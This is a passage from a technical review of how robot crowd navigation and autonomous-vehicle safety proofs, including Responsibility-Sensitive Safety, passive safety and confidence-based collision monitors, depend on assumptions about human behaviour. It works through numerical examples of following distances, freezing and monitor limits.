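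In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, which reported the dining hall trials, Trautman, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the forecast describes people correctly, and add that "presumably, this is untrue".

### When willingness to give way changes

In 2024, Sun and colleagues based a revised account of freezing on this weakness. They define a walker's intent as the path the walker would prefer if there were no obstacles, and flexibility as the walker's willingness to depart from it. In a Gaussian model, flexibility is the spread of the distribution around the intent. They argue that robots hesitate or push in because the robots misjudge people's flexibility, particularly by treating it as fixed throughout an encounter. They call this fault human-robot pacing mismatch. It can occur with a single person, so it could explain poor behaviour at densities too low for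 a crowd to block every path.

The example is also a doorway wide enough for two people. A robot that predicts first and plans afterwards expects the pedestrian to walk straight through, so it dodges unnecessarily. A second robot plans both paths together, but it assumes the pedestrian is as flexible as in open space. It predicts the pedestrian will slow down before the door and then dart through, and plans a similarly aggressive move for itself.

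The doorway calculation above shows how such a forecast goes wrong. If the person's standard deviation is one metre, as it might be in an open hall, and the calculation ignores the door frame, the joint forecast moves the robot only 19 centimetres and puts the person 76 centimetres off-centre. Half of the person's body would then be inside the wall.

Sun and colleagues have the robot plan a probability distribution for each walker at every moment instead of a single path. The distributions should stay as close as possible to what each walker would prefer, while overlapping little enough to be safe. Both the centre and the spread of each distribution can change. In the doorway, with the robot and person each 37 centimetres off-centre, reducing both standard deviations from 50 to 25 centimetres cuts the overlap by about 60% without moving either average path. Near a door, people can make room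 by walking more precisely as well as by stepping aside. In the simulated example, both walkers began adjusting farther from the door and passed through together.

Trautman and Patel had already objected that interaction factors with an adjustable constant, such as *h*, impose a fixed idea of flexibility on everyone. They acknowledged that flexibility might change during an encounter, but didn't know how anyone would measure it. The 2024 paper doesn't solve that problem. Its one simulated doorway, with no human participants, illustrates how a fixed estimate could mislead a robot, but doesn't establish the paper's claim that modelling the change is necessary for good behaviour.

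In *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation*, Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2024) object that many joint planners assume the robot and the pedestrians cooperate toward one shared goal. They model each pedestrian as pursuing their own aims, which include avoiding collisions. Because both sides lose in a crash, the encounter is not the zero-sum game used in reachability analysis. Their planner predicts probabilities of human reactions, since a robot that expects one exact reaction is too assertive.

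### What newer studies add

Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*. Eighty people in Michigan and Toulouse worked in pairs, carrying blocks across a cramped room while a robot drove between the same tables. The robot used the same planner with five ways of predicting people's movements. One ignored people, one assumed they would stand still, and one assumed they would move at constant velocity. The other two were a neural network and a method that, like the joint forecasts above, planned the robot's and the people's paths together.

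A lower average distance between predicted and actual positions did not reliably lead to better navigation, which supports Trautman's view that more accurate prediction is not enough. But the cooperative predictors did no better than the simpler ones, and people often failed to return the robot's cooperation. This counts against the proposed remedy, at least in tight spaces where people are busy with a task. It is consistent with the claim that robots misjudge people's willingness to give way, but the study didn't test whether that willingness changes during an encounter. The study also involved only two people in a room, so its results may not apply to dense crowds.

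*Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in transit spaces, suggests that people's behaviour depends on the robot's pace. In one case, an airport robot stopped in the path of approaching pedestrians, although it would probably have been out of their way if it had kept moving. The pedestrians couldn't tell whether to wait or go. So when a robot stops because it can't predict what people will do, it can make their behaviour harder to predict.

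A robot may not need an explicit model of cooperation. The robot in *Following Is All You Need* (2025) picks a person going its way and follows them, changing leaders when one slows down. It travelled 150 metres along a crowded campus corridor, with more than 40 encounters and a narrow gate, without getting stuck or hitting anyone. The person in front presumably opened up space for the robot. This was a single run, and the method needs somebody to follow, but the result weakens the claim that a robot must anticipate cooperation to move through crowds.

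Training a robot by trial and error in simulated crowds can also lead to the same trade-off. When Trautman and Patel trained one such method in a simulated corridor with 0.5 people per square metre, the robot took routes more than 25% longer than a pedestrian's in 71% of runs. When the method was trained at 0.16 people per square metre, in 21% of runs the robot came closer to people than any two recorded pedestrians had come to each other.

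Simulations can also understate the danger of relying on other people to avoid the robot. In the simulated crowd of *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025), with 0.2 people per square metre, a robot that never reacted to anyone still got across because the simulated people did about 99% of the avoiding. When Trautman and Patel tested their planner that drew 100,000 random combinations, it had no collisions in a standard pedestrian simulator, but came unsafely close to someone in 17% of runs on the recorded crowd. The recorded people couldn't react to the robot, so that figure may exaggerate the danger as much as the simulator understated it. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) adds that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report controlled densities, so it's unclear whether the methods would work in denser ones.

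### Probabilities in a safety guarantee

A verified system that is allowed a small chance of collision may still have no acceptable path if its forecasts ignore how people react to the robot. If the forecast gives a 35% chance of contact at every spot in a crowd, a robot limited to 1% has as few options as it would if people were modeled as unrestricted adversaries.

A cooperative model can restore those options, but a guarantee based on it depends on how people respond to the robot. In the doorway, the robot gets through because the model predicts that the person will probably move 37 centimetres. A worst-case guarantee would have to cover a person who doesn't move, unless the designer excluded such people from the human model. If the model includes them, the robot can still approach the door in case the person makes room, but it has to keep enough distance to stop if they don't.

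## Theorems that assume people keep within limits

A robot may have no safe plan against everything people could do, but still have one against most of it. Its designers leave the rest out of the human model, which makes the theorem conditional: if everyone nearby keeps within certain limits, the robot avoids a certain kind of harm. The theorem still covers the worst that people could do within those limits. Designers have based the limits on ideas of reasonable care, a top speed or traffic law.

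### A following distance with a proof

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules with a mathematical proof. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. They begin by rejecting absolute safety, which would allow an action only if no accident could ever follow from it. Their counterexample is a car surrounded by others on a motorway. It can't stop one of them from steering into it, and it can't get out of the way. Any road with more than two lanes leads to this position, so a car that had to avoid being surrounded would never leave the parking lot.

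They also reject proving safety by mileage. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To show by driving alone that a car is a thousand times safer, its makers would need about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and they would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software.

RSS takes its limits from tort law, which requires people to use reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Drivers can meet this duty only by making reasonable assumptions about each other, and RSS turns those assumptions into numbers. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors call an interpretation of the duty "sound" if it agrees with how people understand the law, which is a different sense of the word from a verifier's soundness. They also want the interpretation to be useful. If a car could change lanes only when nobody else had to adjust,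 it would be careful but would block traffic.

The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. The rear car travels at speed *v* and the front car at speed *w*. The front car may brake at any rate up to *B*. The rear car takes *ρ* seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The gap it needs is

*vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*B*

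or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which the rear car can subtract because the front car doesn't stop on the spot.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The rear car takes one second to respond, accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during that second, and has a guaranteed braking of 4. It covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres before braking, reaching 22 metres per second, and then 22² / 8 = 60.5 metres while braking, a total of 81.5. If the front car brakes at no more than 4, it travels at least 20² / 8 = 50 metres before stopping, so the required gap is 31.5 metres. The last column of the table shows how many cars five metres long could pass in an hour if they kept exactly the required gap.

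| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Required gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 31.5 m | about 1,970 |
| 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | about 1,170 |
| Instant stop | 81.5 m | about 830 |

The guarantee is equally strict in each row because it covers every way of braking up to that row's limit. Road capacity falls by more than half from the first row to the last only because the guarantee has to cover more behaviours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that assuming cars can stop instantly means treating every car ahead as if it were already standing still, which isn't possible in normal traffic.

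Engineers can reduce this distance by improving their own car. If the rear car can guarantee braking at 8, it needs to stay only about 26 metres behind a front car that may also brake at 8. But engineers can't control *B* or find out exactly how well the car ahead brakes.

### What the proof covers, and what happens outside it

A situation becomes dangerous when the gap falls below the required distance. For the next *ρ* seconds, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. It must then brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The gap is exactly the required distance when the danger begins, and the formula makes that distance long enough for this response to prevent a collision. Each later dangerous episode also starts from a safe gap, so by induction the rear car never hits the front car, provided that the front car never brakes harder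 than *B* or drives backwards.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked proof that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel. The proof uses KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

Now suppose the car follows at 31.5 metres because its designers assumed the driver ahead would brake at no more than 4, but that driver brakes at 8. The front car stops after 25 metres, so the rear car has 56.5 metres in which to stop. If it does only what the rules require, it hits the front car at about 14 metres per second, or 51 kilometres per hour. If it holds its speed during the response and then also brakes at 8, it stops after 45 metres. The theorem covers neither outcome, because the driver ahead braked harder than it assumes.

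RSS also gives a strategy to a car between two hostile drivers, the case in which Bahati and colleagues found an empty safe set. It makes each driver responsible for the gap in front, so the middle car has to brake for the leader but doesn't have to escape the follower. RSS sets a separate upper limit on the middle car's acceleration for each other car, and the middle car can satisfy them all by obeying the lowest. If it also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, it might have to brake and accelerate at once. RSS avoids this conflict, but a hostile follower can still crash into the middle car.

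### People on foot and people out of sight

RSS uses different limits for pedestrians and adds rules of priority, which favour pedestrians on residential streets. In one example, a person standing in the road may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for half a second and must then slow down at the same rate. They move 50 centimetres at most, so a car must be able to stop before entering a circle of that radius around them.

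This limit is tight for someone who could walk away, but a robot under it would still freeze in the crowd of 0.55 people per square metre from the earlier calculation. With the same body sizes as before, the robot's centre has to stay at least a metre from every person's centre, but no point on that floor is more than 95 centimetres from the nearest one.

Under RSS, cars have priority on a road with a pavement and may assume that nobody will suddenly run into the road. If a pedestrian steps out while a car is still at a safe distance, the car must brake, because it may not take right of way that others haven't given.

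People hidden behind buildings or parked cars are harder to deal with. *Don't double it* (2026) describes early methods that assumed the worst about every hidden space, such as an infinitely long vehicle emerging at top speed. These methods could cause deadlocks in dense traffic and make the driverless car dangerously unpredictable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a similar problem for a car joining a main road beside a building. Wherever the car is, a hidden vehicle going fast enough would make the merge unsafe, so a car that allowed for every possible speed would never merge.

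RSS therefore lets the car assume that hidden vehicles keep below a speed limit that depends on the road and on who has priority. The car can then approach slowly enough to merge safely. RSS also lets the driver assume that a hidden pedestrian, such as a child behind a parked car, won't jump into the road. This is one of the least convincing limits in RSS. *Don't double it* points out that cyclists often slow down beside parked cars in case a door opens.

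### Robots that stop before contact

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, assumed much less about people. Any number of people or vehicles may move around the robot and change direction at any time, and the only limit on them is a top speed, *V*.

The theorem's guarantee is weaker in return. It is passive safety, which means that the robot never touches anyone while it is moving, though people may still come into contact with it once it has stopped.

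The robot may brake at any time. It may accelerate or choose a new curve only if its distance from every obstacle is greater than

*v*² / 2*b* + *Vv* / *b* + (*a*/*b* + 1)(½*aε*² + *ε*(*v* + *V*))

Here *v* is the robot's speed, *a* its maximum acceleration, *b* its guaranteed braking, and *ε* the longest time between two decisions. The first term is the robot's braking distance. The second is the distance that someone rushing towards it covers while it brakes. The rest allows for what both of them might do before the robot can decide again.

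A robot moving at 1 metre per second that accelerates and brakes at 1 metre per second squared and decides what to do every 0.05 seconds needs 0.6 metres of clearance if nothing else moves. It needs 2.1 metres if people walk at up to 1.4 metres per second, and 7.2 metres if they run at up to 6 metres per second.

In narrow spaces the robot has to slow down. Mitsch and colleagues calculated that, with an obstacle 1.25 metres away, the greatest safe speed falls from 1.48 metres per second if the obstacle is stationary to 0.77 if it can move at 1 metre per second. In a doorway, with 25 centimetres to spare, it falls from 0.61 to 0.12. It falls to zero for one robot with a slower control loop when obstacles can move at up to 2 metres per second.

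The condition is just as restrictive in the crowd on the grid, where a robot passing midway between two people has 17.5 centimetres to spare on each side. If people can walk at 1.4 metres per second, the robot can't exceed about 7 centimetres per second, and it has to stop if anyone comes closer. It can still move slowly, whereas a stricter specification would have left it with no plan.

Mitsch and colleagues propose a monitor that detects broken assumptions by comparing the measurements with the model at every step. If someone moves faster than *V*, the monitor triggers a fail-safe action such as stopping, but this may be too late. Suppose the robot keeps 2.14 metres from people, on the assumption that they walk, and someone runs at it at 6 metres per second. Even if the robot brakes immediately, they collide after about 0.3 seconds, while it is still moving at 0.7 metres per second.

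Passive safety also lets a robot stop in a bad place, such as just in front of someone who has no time to avoid it. Mitsch and colleagues proved a stronger property, passive friendly safety, in which the robot leaves people enough room to stop. This adds *V*² / (2*b*ₒ) + *τV* to the required distance, where *b*ₒ is a person's braking rate and *τ* is their reaction time. If a walker takes half a second to react and slows down at 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs another 1.2 metres. The stronger guarantee needs more assumptions about people, and it shows only that they can avoid a collision, since they may choose not to.

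Guaranteeing that a robot makes progress also requires assumptions about people, because someone could prevent it from ever crossing a junction by standing in the middle. Mitsch and colleagues exclude this by giving the other party a minimum speed, whereas safety depends on a maximum speed. Suppose a person is five metres from the crossing point and never moves slower than 0.5 metres per second. They will pass it within ten seconds, and a robot two metres from the crossing can then accelerate across in about two more. If the minimum speed falls to 0.1 metres per second, the wait could last 50 seconds, and with no minimum there is no deadline.

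### Removing what traffic law forbids

On a road with one lane in each direction, the forward reachable set of an oncoming car soon covers both lanes. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich uses traffic rules to shrink the set. In *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, Althoff and Magdici chose sets over probabilities because a collision probability can't prove that a manoeuvre is collision-free, even under given assumptions.

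The calculation starts with the full reachable set and then removes what the rules forbid. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) illustrates this with a no-passing sign and a rule that the car must stay on the road. Cutting only the forbidden areas out of the map can leave permitted spots that the car could reach only by driving through a forbidden one. The method therefore applies the rules to the whole movement and computes a set guaranteed to contain all the car's legal behaviours.

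*Set-based prediction of pedestrians in urban environments considering formalized traffic rules* (Koschi, Pek and colleagues, 2018) adapted the approach to pedestrians. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) extended it to road users who might be hidden from view.

*SanDRA* (2025) uses the approach to check driving decisions made by a language model. The paper states that the car is guaranteed to avoid collisions as long as other road users follow the assumed traffic rules and the modelling assumptions hold. The system also predicts what others will most likely do, mainly to plan its interactions with them. The safety proof uses the larger sets of all behaviours the assumptions allow, so an unlikely but legal manoeuvre can't invalidate it.

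People often break traffic rules, and CommonRoad's prediction tool, *SPOT*, allows for this. As soon as it detects a violation, it removes the assumptions for that road user alone. This enlarges the set of places that person might occupy and shrinks the area where the robot car may drive. Other researchers adjust the limits to each person's recent behaviour.

Dropping an assumption helps only if there is still time to react. If two cars are driving toward each other at 20 metres per second each, and one crosses the line when they are 60 metres apart, they will meet in 1.5 seconds. Dropping assumptions can also make the car freeze again. On a street where most people ignore the crossing signals, the tool drops the assumed rules for one pedestrian after another until the car has no safe path left.

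### Freedom from blame, and freedom from collisions

The main objection to these theorems is that they guarantee only that the robot won't be to blame for a collision, while people want it not to hit them. The papers' wording encourages this objection, since RSS has "responsibility" in its name, and Mitsch and colleagues informally explain safety as the absence of collisions that are the robot's fault.

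In one RSS example, a car approaches a zebra crossing on a green light while a pedestrian waits on the pavement. The car may drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car hits them and is "not responsible". Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, takes one second to respond and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, the car hits them at about 8 metres per second.

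Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also describe a collision for which they conclude nobody is clearly responsible. A car follows another at a safe distance, and the car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The following car has no room to swerve and hits the stationary vehicle. They reason that the following car made a permitted assumption and that the car that swerved took no part in the collision.

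A defender can reply that the theorems do rule out collisions as long as people keep within the limits. The following-distance formula contains only speeds, times and accelerations, and blame comes in only after someone has exceeded a limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there are no collisions if every road user obeys all the RSS rules. A designer also can't offer the surrounded car on the motorway anything better, because no controller can provide a stronger guarantee.

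RSS also requires more of a robot car than keeping within the rules. If another driver behaves improperly, the car must avoid a collision when it can do so without causing another, even if that means braking harder for a driver who is at fault. This duty is limited because the car plans its escape by assuming that the other driver will continue as before. The passively safe robot protects people differently. If they keep within the assumed speed limit, it is at rest when anyone hits it, which keeps the impact small.

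The reply is convincing for the surrounded car but weaker for the zebra crossing. At 8 metres per second instead of 10, the car would have travelled eight metres while responding and four while braking, and would have stopped just in time. The collision was unavoidable only because of the choice to pass the crossing at normal speed. A designer who leaves a behaviour out of the model therefore has to show whether accounting for it would be impossible or would only require the car to go slower.

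Whoever chooses the limits also decides who is at fault. If *B* is 4, a driver who brakes at 8 to avoid a child has broken the rules, and the car that hits the driver from behind has not. A manufacturer could therefore reduce its liability by choosing a low value. This is one reason Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers. Another is that a high value makes the assumptions fail less often but also makes cars drive extremely defensively. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in a formal logic of obligations and permissions, describes the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

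### The standard for stating assumptions

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, has published one on these assumptions. In the *Overview of P2846* (2022), the standard's working group asks whether a developer should consider that someone could suddenly jump sideways into the road, or only what experience makes reasonably foreseeable. The group chose the latter.

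For a set of driving scenarios, IEEE 2846-2022 defines the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider when building a safety model. It also describes ways to check whether a model takes these assumptions into account. It doesn't require RSS or any other particular model.

A companion document, IEEE (2024) 3321-2024, explains how to choose values for the assumptions, update them as a situation develops and check the results. IEEE warns that complying with it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

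IEEE lists 2846-2022 as an active standard and has approved an amendment, 2846a-2025. The working group has no other projects under way. According to IEEE's (2024) status report, the amendment was meant to add more scenarios and types of road user.

### How often people exceed the limits

A developer also needs to know how often real people break the assumptions, but measurements of this seem to be rare. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the method in IEEE 2846 to information about road users' behaviour. They defined scenarios, identified which features of people's motion mattered for safety, and expressed the assumptions as numerical bounds on that motion. Such work can supply a value for *B* or *V*. To find out how often people break that bound, a developer has to test it on people whose behaviour wasn't used to set it.

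Even the most cautious choice, the highest value ever recorded, will sometimes fail. Suppose a developer records 999 cases of hard braking and sets *B* to the hardest. If the next case comes from the same population, it has a one in a thousand chance of being harder. If a fleet met 10,000 such cases a day, about ten of them would exceed the limit on average.

The chance that someone exceeds the speed limit *V* grows with the size of the crowd. Mitsch and colleagues suggest that designers could set *V* from a probability distribution, for instance at two standard deviations, so that the guarantee becomes a probability of safety. If walking speeds follow a normal distribution and *V* is two standard deviations above the mean, about 2.3% of people walk faster than *V*. Among 20 people whose speeds are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 37%.

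Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' mileage argument against statistical testing also applies to their own assumptions. To show by observation that drivers ahead exceed *B* less than once in a billion hours, a developer would need billions of hours of recordings. In practice, more frequent violations can be acceptable because many do no harm. In the earlier example, the car that braked at 8 avoided a collision even though its designers had assumed the wrong limit for the driver ahead. A developer who relies on this margin needs to measure both how often people exceed the limit and how often the car still stops in time when they do.

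## Simulations and traffic recordings: shrinking the set of human behaviours

A fixed limit on braking or walking speed applies equally to a driver who slows to let the robot in and one who races to close the gap. A robot that watched both drivers could rule out different movements for each. Several groups have therefore built safety monitors that keep the worst-case game but use observations to choose which human controls it must cover. They have tested these monitors mostly on simulated people and recorded traffic.

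### How a robot narrows its worst case

The safety monitor that Tian and colleagues proposed in 2021 belongs to the earlier stage of this work. It first predicts how a driver will respond to the robot, using a Stackelberg game in which the leader chooses a plan assuming the other car will adapt to it, and the follower accommodates that plan. Unlike the reachability game, this one is not zero-sum. The driver's reward depends on speed, comfort, keeping to the lane, progress and avoiding collisions, with weights learned from recorded driving.

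Since people don't always choose the best plan, the game gives each possible trajectory a probability:

*P*(trajectory) ∝ exp(*β* × reward)

The parameter *β* stands for the driver's rationality. At *β* = 0 every trajectory is equally likely, and at a very high *β* the driver almost certainly takes the one with the highest reward. The robot considers six hypotheses: the driver is either a leader or a follower, with a *β* of 0.1, 1 or 20. It compares the driver's last two seconds of movement with what each hypothesis predicted and updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

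*β* therefore measures how far the robot can rely on the game to predict a person's actions. A distracted driver often acts in ways that make little sense for either a leader or a follower, which shifts the robot's belief towards *β* = 0.1.

The robot next averages the predictions of the six hypotheses, weighted by its belief in each, and discards every trajectory whose probability is at or below a threshold *ε* of 0.001. It then finds the lowest and highest acceleration and turning rate at any moment in the remaining trajectories. The reachability game uses these values as the limits on the human's controls, which makes the unsafe set smaller. The game takes too long to solve while driving, so Tian and colleagues computed unsafe sets for many control ranges in advance, and the robot looks up the one it needs.

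Using the extremes adds some caution. If one remaining trajectory brakes at 3 metres per second squared and another accelerates at 1, the driver in the game can choose any acceleration in that range at any moment, and can switch from one extreme to the other.

When *β* is low, the trajectories are about equally likely. If the robot compares fewer than about 1,000 of them, each has a probability above the 0.001 cutoff, so it discards none. The limits then widen to include everything the car can do, and the unsafe set returns to its full size.

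The threshold applies to each trajectory separately, so it doesn't limit the total probability that the robot discards. If 200 trajectories each had a probability of 0.0009, the robot would discard them all, although the driver would have an 18% chance of taking one of them. The range between the extremes might still cover many of the discarded trajectories.

### A driver who speeds up instead of yielding

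Suppose a robot car is about to merge in front of a driver who has three options for the next two seconds: brake at 2 metres per second squared, hold their speed, or accelerate at the same rate. The rewards for these options are 0, −0.5 and −1 for a follower, and −1, −0.5 and 0 for a leader. With so few options, a threshold of 5% can replace 0.001.

The robot assigns a 95% probability to the driver being a highly rational follower. The average forecast gives braking a probability of 96%, holding speed 1% and accelerating 2%. Only braking passes the threshold, so the unsafe set covers only a driver who brakes, but the driver then accelerates.

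| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance of accelerating | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower, *β* = 20 | 95% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Follower, *β* = 1 | 1% | 19% | 8% |
| Follower, *β* = 0.1 | 1% | 32% | 13% |
| Leader, *β* = 20 | 1% | almost 100% | 42% |
| Leader, *β* = 1 | 1% | 51% | 21% |
| Leader, *β* = 0.1 | 1% | 35% | 15% |

The new forecast gives braking 17%, holding speed 18% and accelerating 64%. All three pass the threshold, so a single surprise has restored the whole range of behaviours. Over two seconds, a car that accelerates at 2 metres per second squared gets eight metres farther than one that brakes at the same rate, and the unsafe set now has to include those eight metres.

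If the driver keeps accelerating, the robot becomes more confident that they are leading. After two more observations of acceleration, the probability of braking falls to about 4% and the robot stops guarding against it. The robot still relies on the game to predict the driver and has only revised its estimate of the driver's role. If the driver instead brakes after the first surprise, their behaviour rules out both hypotheses with *β* = 20. The robot then assigns more than half of its belief to *β* = 0.1 and continues to guard against all three options.

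### Results with simulated drivers

Tian and colleagues simulated a robot car merging at a roundabout and changing lanes on a highway. The robot's planner always assumed that the other driver would yield, so the monitor had to correct it when they didn't. One simulated driver followed the Stackelberg game, another followed it with some noise, and a third drove with constant controls, as a distracted person might. They ran each combination 20 times. The table gives the override rate, how often the safety controller took over from the planner.

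| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full unsafe set | Roundabout, inferred limits | Highway, full unsafe set | Highway, inferred limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the game | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it with noise | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Constant controls | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

The robot never collided under either monitor. With a driver who followed the game, the inferred limits cut the overrides at the roundabout by about four-fifths and raised the robot's own reward by 28%. The robot gained almost nothing with the distracted driver, as intended, because it had gone back to the full unsafe set.

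Two further tests each removed one part of the method. When the robot inferred the driver's role but always trusted the game, it collided with the distracted driver in 25% of runs. The other version kept the confidence estimate but used a model of a driver who ignores the robot. It had no collisions, but its override rate at the roundabout was 24.7, slightly worse than with the full unsafe set, even though the driver was following the game. The driver kept reacting to the robot in ways the model didn't account for, so the robot's confidence stayed low. Leaving people's reactions out of the model is the second of the two causes of freezing, and watching people closely did not reduce the overrides while that cause remained.

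These simulations favour the method. The driver who "follows the game" came from the same model that the robot used for its predictions, so the largest gains show how well the method works when that model is right. The distracted driver is a better test, but they behaved oddly from the start, which gave the robot time to detect it. The samples are also small. A robot with a true collision rate of 14% would have a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without a crash.

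### Real drivers enter even the smallest unsafe set

To test real behaviour, Tian and colleagues took 200 encounters between pairs of cars from recorded traffic and treated one car in each pair as the robot. They replayed both cars' movements and stopped the replay as soon as the recorded driver entered the unsafe set. The inferred limits produced much smaller unsafe sets than the unrestricted adversary did, and drivers entered them in fewer encounters, though still in some.

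The study also included a benchmark that no robot could use on the road, because it requires knowing the driver's future actions. At each moment, the researchers set the limits to the lowest and highest controls that the driver used in the next two seconds of the recording. This gave the smallest unsafe set that the method could produce. Even with this set, the method was more cautious than the real drivers.

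Suppose a recorded driver brakes at 3 metres per second squared to let another car pass and then accelerates at 1, within two seconds. The benchmark allows any acceleration between −3 and 1, so a hostile driver inside those limits could accelerate first and close the gap. Tian and colleagues attribute the remaining caution to the way they built the limits and to the zero-sum game itself. A better forecast of the range would therefore not be enough for the robot to drive as people do, because under the zero-sum game it would still plan for a driver who uses that range to cause a crash.

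Like the recorded pedestrians in the crowd tests, these drivers couldn't react to the robot. They were responding to another human-driven car, and might give a robot more room or less room than they gave that car.

### Two other early designs

In their 2021 study of negotiation between drivers, Tian and colleagues used the 15 safe roundabout encounters in which every driver had entered the full unsafe set. A neural network first predicted the driver's most likely path and a range of accelerations, and a leader-follower game then adjusted that range to the driver's apparent willingness to yield. The monitor flagged nine of the 15 encounters as unsafe when it used the network's prediction alone, and four when the game was added.

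This design infers the driver's role but not how well the game fits them. It takes 200 possible acceleration patterns and adds the unsafe set for each, starting with the most probable, until the patterns covered have a total probability of at least 90%. This limits the total probability of the patterns left out, which a threshold on single trajectories doesn't do. However, the limit is loose for a safety monitor, since a driver could have nearly a 10% chance of choosing a pattern that it ignores, even if the forecast is right.

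The smallest time to collision in the four flagged encounters averaged 2.4 seconds, and Tian and colleagues note that people typically regard less than two seconds as dangerous. They conclude that the monitor had become less conservative and could still verify safety. The 15 encounters can support only the first claim, because all of them were safe and a monitor that never flagged anything would have had a perfect score.

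Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, dropped the leader-follower game and applied the confidence parameter to a neural network that forecasts traffic. The network predicts each future control as a normal distribution, and the method divides the variance by *β*. The forecast is unchanged at *β* = 1, and its standard deviation is about 5.8 times as large at 0.03, the lowest value they allowed. *β* can take any value between these two, so the forecast widens smoothly rather than in a few fixed steps.

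They then compute the driver's forward reachable set, which does not account for the robot's ability to respond. A second neural network learns these sets in advance for many ranges of controls, and the robot can check a set in about four milliseconds.

Nakamura and Bansal tested the method on two recorded scenes, chosen because the forecasts were likely to be poor. In one, a driver made a U-turn from the rightmost lane as the robot car approached at 21 metres per second. With the confidence estimate, the robot detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and braked at 4.2 metres per second squared. Without it, the robot detected the danger only 10 metres before the line. It needed 22 metres to stop even at its maximum braking of 10 metres per second squared, so it hit the other car. In the other scene, a driver set off too early from a stop sign. The robot detected the danger at 48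 metres with the estimate, but at only 6 metres without it, and crashed again.

These two scenes show that the mechanism can work, but they aren't an independent test, because Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lowest value of *β* by hand on the same scenes. The method also never returns to an unrestricted adversary. It keeps only the middle 7.5% of each forecast distribution, a figure they chose to match the size of the reachable sets in earlier work. Even at the lowest confidence, the widened range covers only about 41% of the probability in the original forecast for a single control.

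### When the limits widen too late

All three designs start from a narrow range of behaviours and widen it when a driver does something unexpected or a new forecast arrives. By then the robot may have committed to a manoeuvre that is safe only if drivers stay within the narrow range.

Suppose a robot car is moving at 5 metres per second, is three metres from a lane it is due to cross, and needs 2.5 seconds to get clear of that lane. A driver in the lane is 20 metres from the crossing point, moving at 10 metres per second. The robot predicts that the driver will brake at 2 metres per second squared, and so will still be more than a metre from the crossing point when the robot is clear. If the driver accelerates at 2 metres per second squared instead, they will reach the crossing point after 1.7 seconds, before the robot is clear.

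The robot can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 2.5 metres to stop and has to start braking within a tenth of a second. If it takes half a second to recognise what the driver is doing, it can't stop before the lane. Speeding up doesn't help either, because even at 3 metres per second squared the robot takes 1.9 seconds to clear the lane.

Going back to the full unsafe set at this point makes the monitor's warning correct, but the robot is already inside that set, and no control is guaranteed to get it out. To avoid this for certain, the robot would have to stay outside the full unsafe set from the beginning, and the narrower limits would then bring no benefit. The guarantee therefore covers only drivers who stay within the current limits until the robot is out of the way. A driver who behaves as expected at first but changes their mind halfway through the manoeuvre would be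 a harder test than one who is distracted from the start.

### Setting the margin from past errors

More recent designs try to measure how wrong a forecast is likely to be before the robot relies on it. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) combines a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the robot may use up its safety margin, with conformal risk control, which adds a buffer based on past forecasting errors.

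Their barrier function is *h* = *d*² − 1, where *d* is the distance in metres between the robot and a person. It is zero at one metre, the closest distance they allow. The robot may choose only controls for which

rate of change of *h* + *h* ≥ 0

so *h* can fall quickly while it is large but must stop falling when it reaches zero. At a distance of three metres, *h* is 8, and the gap may close at up to 1.33 metres per second. At 1.5 metres it may close at only 0.42, and at one metre it may not close at all.

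The rate of change also depends on how the person moves, which the robot has to forecast. Gonzales and colleagues use conformal risk control to deal with the error in that forecast. They run many simulated encounters and record the difference between the predicted and true values of the barrier condition. They then look for the smallest buffer *λ* that keeps the average amount by which errors exceed *λ* below a chosen level. During the encounter, the robot must keep the left side of the condition at or above *λ* instead of zero.

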